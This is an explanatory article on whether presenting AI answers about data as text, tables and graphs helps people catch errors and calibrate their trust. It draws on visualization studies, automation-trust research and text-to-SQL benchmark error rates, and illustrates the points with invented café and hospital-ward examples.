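# Showing AI answers as text, tables and graphs so that people can check them and trust them appropriately

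## What it means to check an AI answer through several formats

Many AI tools now answer a question about data in several formats at once, as a few sentences of text, a table of figures and a graph. Usually, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns the question into a single database query, and the tool presents the same results in each format. Designers offer several formats partly to make answers easier to understand. They also hope that people will compare the formats, catch mistakes and trust the answer no more than it deserves. Few researchers have directly tested whether people do this, so much of the evidence comes from related research on AI-assisted data analysis, on text compared with graphs, and on how pilots and plant operators use automation.

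Suppose a café owner uploads her till records for February and asks whether the café is busier on weekdays or at weekends (the figures are invented). The tool replies that weekdays are busier, with takings of £8,000 against £5,400 at weekends. Under the sentence is a table:

| Part of the week | Takings in February |
|---|---|
| Weekdays | £8,000 |
| Weekends | £5,400 |

Under the table is a bar graph, with a tall bar for weekdays and a shorter one for weekends.

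The designers of such a display want the owner to compare the three formats. The sentence gives the tool's answer, the table gives the exact figures, and the graph shows the size of the gap at a glance. If the sentence had £4,500 for weekends and the table had £5,400, she would know that at least one of them was wrong. Comparing one presentation of an answer with another, or with its source, to find errors is called cross-checking. Going back to the till records is therefore also cross-checking, and it is a stronger check because the records existed before the tool processed them.

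### The design idea and its standing

In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) describe LinkQ, a tool they built for querying a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as a network of things and the relations between them. The language model first clarifies the user's question, then looks up the identifiers it needs and writes a query. When the user runs the query, LinkQ shows the results as a table and a graph, and the model writes a summary of them.

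One of LinkQ's four design goals assigns each format a purpose: text for interpretation, tables for systematic verification, and graphs for exploration. Together they should let users cross-check the results and so "reinforce their trust and understanding". (Li and colleagues write "cross-validating", which has a different meaning in statistics.) The graph in LinkQ is a diagram of linked items, not a bar or line chart, so applying these purposes to ordinary charts is a small extrapolation.

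This was a design goal, not a finding. Li and colleagues based their goals on earlier research and on work with four data scientists who regularly use knowledge graphs. They surveyed the data scientists' preferences, then showed them sketches and prototypes in three feedback sessions. This is decent evidence of what some practitioners want from a tool, but not that people with three formats catch more mistakes than people with one, because the project did not compare the two groups. When the team later watched 14 practitioners use the finished system, some of them trusted wrong answers partly because of the displays.

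LinkQ's table and graph show what the database returned, but the model writes the summary, so LinkQ puts a caution icon beside model-written content. Comparing the summary with the table tests whether the model described the rows faithfully. For example, the table can expose a misstated number in the summary, which is a rendering error, a mistake made while producing one format. If the query itself was wrong, the table, graph and summary all repeat the mistake, so comparing them won't reveal this shared error.

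### Which products show several formats

Genie, made by the data company Databricks, is the closest of the commercial tools to the LinkQ arrangement. According to Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, a single answer can contain a written summary, a result table, a graph where one applies, the generated query, the names of the source tables and the filters applied. Users can also open an outline of how Genie interpreted the question. Databricks, which now calls Genie spaces Genie Agents, warns that Genie can make mistakes and asks users to check its answers.

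Looker, Google's business-reporting software, has a similar assistant, described in Google Cloud's *Converse with Looker data*. Its answers may include text, a graph or a data table, and separate controls open plain-language explanations of how it interpreted the question and calculated the result. In Google's example, a user asks for monthly sales of hot drinks and smoothies in 2023, with the best month for each, and the assistant replies with a line graph that marks July for both. July is an odd peak for hot drinks, at least in the northern hemisphere, and a reader who wondered about it would want the monthly figures and the filters more than another graph of the same data.

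Snowflake (2026), another data company, lets users of its CoWork assistant save, share and refresh the tables and charts that the assistant generates in reply to questions. Its product overview also promises "traceability to source data and queries". According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can analyse uploaded files and present the results in tables "for row-by-row review" and in static and interactive charts. OpenAI asks users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis* shows a table in which weekday sales are higher than weekend sales, and a chart of total revenue for each.

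General-purpose assistants have also moved beyond prose, with a different aim. *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025) announced that AI Mode in Google's search engine would compose answers from images, tables, grids and small interactive tools, such as a loan calculator that the model codes on the spot. *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* announced similar experiments in Google's chat app. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* introduced visuals in line with the text of Claude's replies. In October 2026, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, an "Intelligent UI" that mixes text, visuals and interactive elements. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just changed how it works with 'Intelligent UI'* reports that ChatGPT produced a calculator with sliders when asked how much a 55-year-old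 saving £500 a month could put aside for retirement.

In Genie, the summary, table and graph all present one query result, so a reader can compare them. An interactive display such as a retirement calculator may leave little to cross-check, because it replaces much of the prose that it might otherwise confirm or contradict. Moving the slider usefully shows how far the answer depends on an assumption, but it will not reveal a wrong formula unless the user already has some idea of the right result. The companies do not claim that it will. Anthropic describes its visuals as an aid to understanding, and Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *ChatGPT s'arme de graphiques et d'outils interactifs pour éclaircir ses explications*, writes that OpenAI's change is meant to make explanations easier to understand.

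### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms used to judge these displays predate the products. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on psychology, sociology and organisational research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning what the person does with the automation or, here, with the AI answer.

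Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because, on their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A café owner who doubts an AI tool may still use its answer because she has to post the staff rota in ten minutes. Another owner may trust the tool completely but set its answer aside because his accountant insists on doing the sums by hand. Asking people how much they trust a display can therefore give different results from watching what they do with its answers.

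Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also define resolution as how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity as how closely that trust tracks a particular function of the system or the system's performance at a particular moment.

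LinkQ's test results show why it is not enough for a user's trust to match a tool's accuracy on average. Li and colleagues asked LinkQ 120 questions of five types. It answered 91.7% of the comparative questions correctly but only 54.2% of the "intersection" questions, which ask for something that meets several conditions. The average over the five types was about 78%. Newer models would probably do better, though perhaps just as unevenly. A user who expected LinkQ to be right 78% of the time on every question would be well calibrated on average, but would trust its comparative answers too little and its intersection answers far too much. A table or graph therefore needs to help readers judge the particular answer, which a general impression of the tool's quality cannot do.

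### Four outcomes of accepting or rejecting an answer

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they found that false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse comes from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) applied both terms to automated aids, which are more like an AI answer than a ship's navigation system is.

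For a single answer, which is either right or wrong and which a person either accepts or rejects, there are four possible outcomes:

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The answer is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A display that only makes people more willing to accept AI answers will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. If most of the answers in a trial are right, the display will still look like a success. A good display has to make people more likely to accept right answers and more likely to reject wrong ones, which it can do only by showing them something that differs between the two.

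Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, which the four cells don't show. The café owner might use the answer for a draft rota, then look at the till records before making it final. The cells also record outcomes but not how people reached them. Someone who accepts a right answer without reading it is counted in the same cell as someone who checked every row, although only the second person would have been protected if the answer had been wrong.

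### Understanding, finding errors and trusting

LinkQ's design goal mentions verification, understanding and trust within two sentences, and product announcements also tend to blur them, but a display can improve any one of them without the others. Researchers can test whether a display helps understanding by asking people what the answer claims and what follows from it. They can test whether it helps people find errors by including some unmarked wrong answers and counting how many are caught. They can measure trust by asking people how confident they feel, but that doesn't show whether the answer deserved their confidence. "Reinforcing" trust is therefore an odd aim, because a display that works should weaken trust when the answer is wrong.

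The answer the café owner received is wrong. She compares the sentence, the table and the graph, finds that they match exactly, and trusts the answer more than she would have trusted the sentence alone. But the tool compared total takings when the question was about how busy a typical day is, and all three formats repeat that mistake. February has 20 weekdays and 8 weekend days, so the café took an average of £400 on a weekday and £675 on a weekend day. She understands the display, but comparing the formats did not reveal the error. If she now moves staff from Saturday to Tuesday, she will have over-relied on the answer.

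Agreement between formats justifies some extra confidence in an answer, but less than it seems to. Suppose that of every 100 answers from such a tool, 20 rest on a wrong query and another 5 have a correct table but a slip in the sentence. Before any checking, an answer has a 75% chance of being entirely right. An owner who compares the sentence with the table every time will catch the 5 slips. Of the 95 answers that remain, 20 still rest on a wrong query and 75 are right, or about 79%, so careful comparison justifies only four percentage points of extra confidence. If three matching displays leave her feeling 95% sure, most of the increase is unjustified. An owner who glances at the displays without comparing them has no reason to be more confident than before.

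A different table, with a row for each day of the week, could have helped. It would have shown takings of about £1,600 for each weekday and £2,700 for each weekend day, and the claim that weekdays are busier would have looked wrong straight away.

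## Choosing formats to suit the question and the reader

The café owner needed a table by day of the week, but if she had asked whether trade picked up during the month, a line graph would have suited her better than a column of 28 figures. Researchers have compared text, tables and graphs for decades, mostly to find out which format helps people answer questions or make good decisions. The experiments described here tested what people did with accurate data, not whether they noticed an AI tool's errors. The results can still help a designer choose formats, because a reader who misunderstands a graph is unlikely to use it to catch a mistake.

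### What tables, graphs and text do well

A table is good for exact values. The owner can find the takings for the second Saturday by looking along one row, and she can add up a column to test a total. To see a trend, though, she has to hold several numbers in her head and compare them. A graph turns the numbers into lengths or positions, so a steady rise or one odd day stands out without any arithmetic. But a graph without labels is less precise, because a bar for £5,400 looks much like a bar for £5,500.

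Text is good for selecting and emphasizing information. In a sentence, a writer can pick out the one day in 28 that matters, explain that a carnival passed the door that day, and state whether the figures include tax. Tables and graphs do this badly without notes. But readers of text depend on the writer's choices and usually can't tell what the writer left out.

In 1991 Iris Vessey, an information-systems researcher, proposed the theory of cognitive fit to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results. She divided simple tasks into symbolic tasks, which require particular values, such as the takings on one date, and spatial tasks, which require relationships between values, such as whether takings rose faster early or late in the month. Tables emphasise symbolic information, while graphs emphasise spatial information.

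According to Vessey, people build a mental picture of a problem from both the display and the task. When the two match, they can work on the problem directly. Otherwise, they have to convert one kind of information into the other, for example by reading values off an axis, which takes time and causes mistakes. So experimenters who asked for values should tend to find that tables work better, and those who asked about patterns should tend to find that graphs do.

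The theory is less helpful for a question like "Are weekends busier, and by how much?", which is half spatial and half symbolic. It is also about graphs and tables, so applying it to text extends it.

In a recent experiment, the better format depended on the question, which fits the theory well. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), people examined collections of language-model outputs as either a graph or a plain list. When 36 people judged which collections were more varied, their accuracy was 0.12 higher with the graph. Another task was to understand a single collection, and the 26 people who tried both formats for it were slightly more accurate with the list, by 0.057.

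AI systems that read data show a similar pattern. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents that could see only charts with agents that could see only text and numbers. The two groups had similar overall scores, but the text-only agents were better at looking up numbers, locating information and checking conditions. This is weak evidence about people, whose eyes and working memory limit them in different ways.

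### What a summary can hide

The statistician Francis Anscombe made a famous case for graphs in 1973 with four invented datasets. Each has 11 points, and each point has an x value and a y value. In all four datasets x averages 9, y averages 7.5, the correlation between x and y is about 0.82, and the best-fitting straight line is y = 3 + 0.5x. Anyone who saw only these statistics would think the datasets were practically the same. A graph of the points shows otherwise:

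| Dataset | What the graph shows | Is the line a fair summary? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Points scattered loosely around a rising line | Yes |
| Second | A smooth curve that rises, levels off and starts to fall | No, because it keeps rising where the data fall |
| Third | Ten points almost exactly on a shallower line, and one far above it | No, because the one outlier makes it too steep |
| Fourth | Ten points with the same x value, and one far to the right | No, because the slope depends entirely on one point |

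If a tool summarised any of these datasets as "y rises by about half a unit for each unit of x", its arithmetic would be correct, but the sentence would be a good description of only the first. A reader with the full table could spot the repeated x values in the fourth dataset, but would find the curve in the second harder to see.

The café's figures could hide something similar. Its average of £675 for a weekend day might come from eight similar days, or from six ordinary days at £500 each and a carnival weekend at £1,200 a day. In the second case, the owner would overstaff most weekends if she planned for the average. A graph with a bar for each day would show the two unusual days immediately, but neither the sentence nor the two-bar graph she received shows them. A tool has to plot the underlying data, not only the summary, to provide the benefit that Anscombe demonstrated.

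### Expert text and computer text in intensive care

Graphs of underlying data can also be hard to interpret. In neonatal intensive care units, which treat premature and seriously ill babies, monitors plot heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen and other measurements over time. The graphs contain many false signals, such as a reading that drops to zero because a probe has fallen off. Doctors and nurses have to decide which changes are real and whether to act on them.

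*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) followed up an experiment by Law and colleagues (2005). Law's team showed 40 neonatal doctors and nurses real, anonymised cases, half as graphs and half as text. Two human experts had written the text to describe the measurements without interpreting them medically. For each case, the staff chose from 18 possible actions, including doing nothing. They chose more of the appropriate actions when they read the text, and took about as long with either format. Most still said they preferred the graphs.

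Expert summaries take too long to write for routine use on a ward, so van der Meulen and colleagues added text from a computer program called BT-45. They tested 35 staff on 24 new cases, each covering about 45 minutes of readings. Every participant saw eight cases as graphs, eight as expert text and eight as computer text, and the team varied which cases appeared in each format. Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the summaries, so their attitudes to automation probably had little effect on the results.

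The score for each case was the proportion of the appropriate actions that a person chose minus the proportion of the inappropriate ones, so a perfect score was 1. Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35. The average scores were 0.39 for expert text, 0.34 for computer text and 0.33 for graphs.

These differences are small, and the overall effect of format just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060). In direct comparisons, staff did better with expert text than with graphs, as in 2005, and also better than with computer text. Computer text and graphs did not differ detectably, but the experiment had too few participants to show that they are equally good. The second experiment was also not fully independent of the first, because 12 of the 35 staff had taken part in both, about three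 years apart.

Part of the advantage of expert text probably came from how the experts selected and organized the information. They left out false signals and concentrated on clear, sustained changes. Their summaries also grouped related measurements and were more coherent than the program's. The experiment compared an expert's selection in words with a fuller record in pictures, so it can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the selection.

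A modern language model writes more fluently than BT-45 did, but its summaries will help only if it also selects the right information. Selection also makes checking harder, because a reader who sees only the summary can't judge whether a measurement that the writer dismissed as noise was real. A later review of intensive-care displays, *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, likewise found that computer-written summaries had not improved decisions compared with graphs, though it cited only two studies.

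### Graph literacy among nurses

Averages can also hide differences between readers. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2014), Febretti, Sousa and colleagues tested software that suggested changes to the care of dying patients. They randomly assigned 60 nurses to one of four versions. One was a control that gave no suggestions. The other three gave the same suggestions, either in text alone, with a graph of how a symptom had changed and might change, or with a table of the same trend.

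Each nurse planned the care of two simulated patients. The team scored the nurses on the percentage of recommended actions they took, divided by the minutes they spent. Nurses scored higher with suggestions shown as text, a table or a graph than with the control version, and the team detected no difference between the three formats.

The team also measured the nurses' graph literacy, their ability to read graphs and draw conclusions from them. Among nurses who used the graph, those with higher graph literacy tended to score higher. The rank correlation was 0.60 (p = 0.003), which means that in roughly four out of five pairs of nurses, the one who was better at reading graphs also scored higher. Graph literacy had no clear relationship with scores in the other groups.

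Much of this effect was a difference in speed. Nurses with low graph literacy still took many of the recommended actions when they had a graph or a table, but they needed longer to interpret it. The delay would matter on a busy ward, and also to someone deciding whether to keep checking an AI answer.

The experiment is weak evidence for detailed rules about which readers should see which format. Each group had only 13 to 16 nurses, and only eight nurses overall had high graph literacy, or about two per group. The text version also left out the trend, so it differed from the others in content as well as format. The correlation is strong enough to take seriously, but someone should repeat the experiment with more people and the same information in every format.

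### Does it help to show text and a graph together?

An AI tool can combine text and graphs, and some experiments have tested the two together. In the largest, reported in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) recruited 442 people through social media to play a weather game. In each of four simulated weeks, players looked at temperature forecasts and sent an ice-cream seller to one of two places, then chose the three shifts out of four that were least likely to be rainy. They said each time how confident they were.

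Some players saw forecasts as graphs, some as computer-generated text and some as both. The team used two styles of text. For a 30% chance of rain, one style described rain as "possible - less likely than not", while the other, modelled on television forecasters, said "Mainly dry with sunny spells". Scores did not differ significantly between the two, so the team combined them:

| Format | Average score, all players | Average confidence, all players | Average score, women |
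|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 81 | 78.5% | 61 |
| Text only | 101 | 66% | 114 |
| Text and graph | 118 | 83.7% | 118 |

Players with both text and graphs scored significantly higher than players with graphs alone. Adding graphs to text made players much more confident but did not significantly raise their scores. Players with text alone were the least confident, yet on average they outscored players with graphs alone.

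The score depended on players' confidence as well as their choices. Confident players won more when the weather turned out as they expected and lost more when it didn't. The cautious players in the text-only group may have scored well partly because they avoided large losses, which is useful but isn't the same skill as picking the right shift.

Most of the gain came from women, whose average score almost doubled when they had text instead of graphs. Men scored about the same with every format. Gkatzia and colleagues suggest that women may do better at verbal tasks than at spatial ones, but experience might also explain part of the difference, as it seems to have done among the nurses. Their longer account of the game, *Data-to-Text Generation Improves Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, reports that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had learnt how scientists use computer models, and that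 players with that background tended to understand the forecasts better. The two accounts also differ on whether gender by itself predicted performance, so a designer would be unwise to choose formats by gender.

McNutt, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots*, asked 83 sighted people factual questions about an unfamiliar kind of graph. UpSet plots show how groups overlap, for example how many tennis players have won each combination of the four major tournaments. Every participant used a graph alone, text alone and both together, with a different dataset each time. A rule-based program wrote the text.

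Averaged over the three datasets, people answered about 87% of the questions correctly with the graph, 90% with the text and 91% with both. They did significantly better with both than with the graph alone (p = 0.01), though a second statistical test, a Bayes factor, gave little evidence either way. They did not do significantly better with both than with text alone. People took longest with text alone, averaging 2 minutes 45 seconds, against about 2 minutes with the graph. One participant said that cross-checking the graph against the text took a little longer but gave greater confidence in the answer.

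Results from the tennis dataset suggest that adding a second format can fail to help even when it contains the right answer. People answered 79% of the tennis questions correctly with the graph, 88% with the text and 82% with both. Most of the difference came from one question, which asked whether the groups were similar in size. McNutt and colleagues suspect that some people looked at the bars for the overlaps instead of the bars for the groups. The text gave people no reason to make that mistake, yet those who had both formats did only slightly better than those with the graph alone, so some of them may have looked only at the graph. Each of these comparisons included fewer than 30 people, so the evidence is only suggestive.

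*UncertaintyVis* (2026) describes a system that turns uncertain statements in text into charts. Its interviews also suggest that charts can raise readers' confidence whether or not they improve accuracy. One of the 12 participants valued using the chart to double-check their reading of the text. Another said that charts "destroyed trust", because they took longer to understand than the text and gave less exact figures. Graphs can also persuade people, which is dangerous when the answer is wrong.

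### Text, graphs and speech when outcomes are uncertain

Some assistants read their answers aloud, and speech seems to affect people differently from text with the same content. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked 109 people to decide 12 times whether to salt a road before a cold night. Salting cost $1,000 of an imaginary budget, and an unsalted road that froze cost $3,000. The cheapest policy on average was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three, because the expected loss from not salting was then at least $1,000.

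Each person saw a graph of likely temperatures, read a description of them or heard one in a synthetic voice. People given text or graphs made mostly rational decisions and switched to salting at about the right temperature. They were less confident with text than with graphs, as in the weather game. People who heard the forecast took the risk of leaving the road unsalted more often, yet they gave it the highest ratings for trust, which the researchers measured by asking how clear, accurate and useful it was. Adding hedging words such as "might" and "could" made no detectable difference.

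A follow-up with 218 people, *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), tested more voices and showed part of a graph beside the text or the audio player. Listeners again made more risky decisions, but they did not trust the forecast significantly more than the other participants did. Readers of the text were slightly less confident than listeners, though they made rational decisions more often. Stokes and colleagues removed the temperature scale from the graph to make people use the words, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary combinations of text and graph.

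The finding about risky decisions is firmer because it appeared in both experiments. Listeners have to replay speech to check what it said, and roughly 70% of them in each experiment played the forecast only once. An assistant that reads out an answer with several figures should therefore also show them on a screen, where the user can go back to them.

### Who wants a chart in a chat?

People also have strong preferences about format. In two online studies for *Would You Like A Chart With That?* (2019), Hearst and Tory asked 89 people which of several chatbot replies they would like. For example, when the question was whether weightlifting or taekwondo has more events, people could choose from two replies with text alone and two with text and a bar graph. Across all the questions, they chose text alone 41% of the time.

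Most participants chose the same format, text or graph, for both of their questions (89% in the first study and 82% in the second). Those who chose text wanted a short reply, but they preferred one that gave the values (15 events against 8) to one that only named the winner. Those who chose graphs mostly wanted more than they had asked for, such as bars for other sports as well as the two in the question. However, some people found a graph with 14 countries overwhelming.

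Hearst and Tory told participants to imagine a chatbot and assumed that it had understood the question and answered correctly. The extra bars might be more useful when the answer could be wrong. Someone who knows how many events rowing has could notice that its bar is the wrong height and start to doubt the others. People who see no reason to doubt the answer can reasonably regard the extra bars as clutter, so a preference survey may undervalue the context they would need to check an answer.

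*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard, a screen of graphs and figures. Of 20 participants, 12 found the chatbot more useful, two preferred the dashboard and six rated them equally. But neither was better overall, and the results depended on how directly each gave an answer, how easily people could check that answer, and how capable the users were.

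The format people prefer is a poor guide to how well they perform with it. Most staff in the 2005 intensive-care experiment preferred graphs but made better decisions with text. In *Beyond One Output*, people's preferences had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with their accuracy. In the UpSet experiment, 57 of the 83 people liked text and graph together best, although answers were hardly more accurate with both than with text alone. A designer can respect preferences by letting people show or hide a graph, but should test separately whether they understand it.

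### Matching the format to the question and the reader

Few of these experiments included a table. McNutt and colleagues mention one from 2012 in which Prasad and Ojha compared text, tables and graphs using simple data. People gave more correct answers with text than with the other two formats, but took longer. The wider literature also mostly covers comprehension and memory. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on combining text with graphs, found 23 papers that tested the effect of text in experiments, and most focused on those two outcomes.

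The suggestions below are starting points for making an answer understandable, but none of the evidence behind them shows that the recommended formats help people detect AI errors.

| Question or reader | Format to put first | What to add | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did we take on the second Saturday?" | Table, or a sentence with the figure | The date and units | Cognitive fit |
| "Is trade rising, and were any days unusual?" | Graph of the daily figures | Labels on unusual days | Cognitive fit and Anscombe's datasets |
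| "Are weekends busier than weekdays, and by how much?" | Sentence giving both daily averages | Graph with a bar for each day | Cognitive fit, and the preferences that Hearst and Tory found |
| "What should I do about these noisy readings?" | Text that an expert has written or reviewed | Graph of the full readings | Two intensive-care experiments, though neither tested the combination |
| "How likely is rain, and what should I plan?" | Text with the probabilities | Graph, especially for people who use graphs often | Weather game and road-salting experiments |
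| A reader who finds graphs difficult | Text | A simple table, or a graph with an explanation | Febretti and colleagues, from small groups |
| A reader who is good with graphs and needs a trend | Graph | Exact values on request | Febretti and colleagues, from small groups |
| Someone who wants a quick reply on a phone | One sentence with the main values | Graph on request | Hearst and Tory, from stated preferences |
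| Someone listening to the answer | Short spoken answer | The same figures on a screen | Both road-salting experiments, which did not test this remedy |

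## Working out which errors a second format can expose

Comparing formats can expose a rendering error that affects only one of them, but not an error that appears in all of them, like the café's. A designer can work out in advance which errors a comparison could catch by tracing the steps from the question to the answer on the screen.

### From the question to the screen

Suppose an infection-control nurse asks an AI tool which of two hospital wards had the higher infection rate last month. In this invented example, Ward A had 12 infections in 2,400 patient-days and Ward B had 9 in 1,200, where a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day. The rates are 5.0 infections per 1,000 patient-days in Ward A and 7.5 in Ward B, so the right answer is Ward B.

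The tool takes "highest rate" to mean "most infections". It writes a query that counts the infections in each ward, and the database correctly returns 12 and 9. The summary names Ward A, the table lists it first, and the graph gives it the taller bar. Because all three agree, the nurse cannot find the mistake by comparing them.

Other mistakes could have entered at other steps:

| Step | Example of a mistake | Where the mistake appears |
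|---|---|---|
| Staff record the data | They leave out some infections | All formats |
| The nurse asks her question | She doesn't say which kind of infection she means | All formats |
| The tool interprets the question | It compares counts instead of rates | All formats |
| The tool writes the query | It counts an infection twice if the patient had two tests | All formats |
| The database returns the result | The tool keeps only the first 100 rows | All formats |
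| The model writes the summary | It writes 21 instead of 12 | Summary only |
| The tool lays out the table | It puts the figures under the wrong headings | Table only |
| The tool draws the graph | It swaps the labels on the bars | Graph only |

The mistakes in the first five rows are shared errors, and those in the last three are rendering errors. The last column assumes that the tool produces each format directly from the database result. If it writes the summary first and then draws the graph from the numbers in the summary, a misstated number will appear in both. A designer therefore needs to ask the developers what source the tool uses for each format.

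A slightly different table would have exposed the ward mistake:

| Ward | Infections | Patient-days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2,400 |
| B | 9 | 1,200 |

The nurse could now see that Ward B had three-quarters as many infections in half as many patient-days. A column for the rate would save her the division. The table helps because it adds the patient-days, which the query had left out. A sentence giving them would have helped too, but another graph of the infection counts would not.

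Some errors show up only at an intermediate step. When LinkQ looks up the identifiers for a query, it may choose the wrong one if, say, several entries are called "Poseidon". It could then write an otherwise correct query about the wrong film. Li and colleagues therefore gave LinkQ a table that lists each identifier in the query with its name and a short description. People can use it to spot a wrong identifier that they might miss in a table of results.

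### How often current models write the wrong query

Researchers usually test models by asking them questions about a database in plain English and running the queries the models write, often in SQL, the standard language for databases. In most of these tests, a query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query.

Leading models now make few mistakes on some sets of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 made none on the questions that *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) selected from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), the best open models answered almost all 82 questions correctly.

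Other tests are harder. *FlinkEval* (2026) covers streaming data, which keeps arriving while the query runs. *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026) tests conversations in which users ask one question after another. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) uses databases that store documents instead of tables, and *BIRD-INTERACT* includes ambiguous requests that the model has to clarify. Error rates in these tests were much higher:

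| Test | Model | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| *FlinkEval* | GPT-6 Astra | 21% of questions |
| *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* | Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched on | 22% of questions |
| *AptMQL-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% of questions, or 30% with background notes |
| *BIRD-INTERACT* | GPT-5 | 83% or 91% of tasks not completed, depending on the set-up |

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better on the ambiguous requests. Results also depend on a model's settings. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on company data, Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, but it scored about 27 points more at extra-high reasoning effort than at low. A tool that runs a leading model at low effort may therefore make many more mistakes than the model's best results suggest.

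Most of the wrong queries run without an error message. In *AptMQL-Bench*, about 98.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's queries ran, but many gave the wrong answer. Its accuracy rose by 13 percentage points when it had background notes on the questions, so many of its mistakes were probably misunderstandings. In *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL*, nearly all the remaining failures of Claude models with reasoning switched on were also queries that ran without an error but returned a wrong result. A tool could turn any of these wrong results into a tidy table and graph.

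*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect flaws in the question itself. It took 1,800 ordinary database questions and introduced a flaw into each, such as an ambiguous word, a contradiction or a request for data that the database did not hold. In one example, a question asks about the "person with id 5" when the database doesn't make clear who counts as a person. A model may interpret "person" as "actor" without flagging the ambiguity and write a query that runs.

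Without a warning, the 16 models that Lin and colleagues tested detected about 32% of the flaws in the questions on average. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, detected 49%. A mild warning that the question might contain an error helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then detected 71% of the flaws and still accepted 99% of the original questions. Telling the models that every question was flawed made many of them reject good questions too, and GPT-5.4 wrote queries for only 22% of the original questions. The flaws were deliberate, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would get a misleading answer.

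Published error rates may also be inaccurate, because the reference answers may be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples checked from BIRD and 62.8% of the 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. Correcting a sample of 100 BIRD questions raised one system's score from 62% to 81% and lowered another's from 56% to 52%. A designer should therefore measure a tool's error rate on questions from its own users, using answers checked by someone who knows the data.

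Error rates for drawing charts and summarising tables are harder to find. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) measures queries and charts separately, but it counts a chart script as successful if it produces a valid image, so a graph with the ward labels swapped would pass. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) tests written answers more strictly, by comparing them with the rows that the query returned. Answers that invent numbers or contradict the rows get the lowest mark, as does "No results found" when the query failed. If the query ran and returned nothing, "No results found" counts as a faithful answer.

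### What agreement between text and a graph is worth

With assumed error rates, a designer can calculate how much a careful comparison would help. Suppose that:

- The query is wrong for 10% of questions, and a wrong query always leads to a wrong answer.
- The tool makes a rendering error in 5% of summaries and 5% of graphs. These errors occur independently of each other and of the query error.
- If the summary and graph both contain rendering errors, they never show the same wrong answer. A rendering error also never corrects a wrong query by accident.
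- The reader compares the summary with the graph and notices every difference.

The summary is right only if the query is right and the model describes the result correctly, which happens 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. Someone who reads only the text will get a wrong answer 14.5% of the time.

The summary and graph agree when neither contains a rendering error, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. But the query is as likely to be wrong for these answers as for any others, so 10% of the agreeing answers are still wrong. Comparing the formats cuts the error rate from 14.5% to 10%, and adding a table from the same query can't reduce it further.

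If the rendering error rate fell to 1%, the text alone would be wrong 10.9% of the time, and text that agreed with the graph would still be wrong 10% of the time. As models get better at writing summaries, comparing formats becomes less useful unless the models also get better at writing queries. The calculation shows only how much agreement should reassure a perfectly attentive reader, and real people may find it more reassuring than that.

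### Comparing two separately written queries

A tool could catch some shared errors by writing a second query from scratch and comparing the results. Suppose that each query is wrong for 10% of questions and that the failures are independent. Both queries will be right for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of questions and both wrong for 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Suppose too that right queries always give the same answer, and that a fifth of the double failures happen to match, or 0.2% of all questions. The two answers then agree for 81.2% of questions, and only 0.2 ÷ 81.2, or about 0.25%, of those agreeing answers are wrong. (This calculation leaves out rendering errors.)

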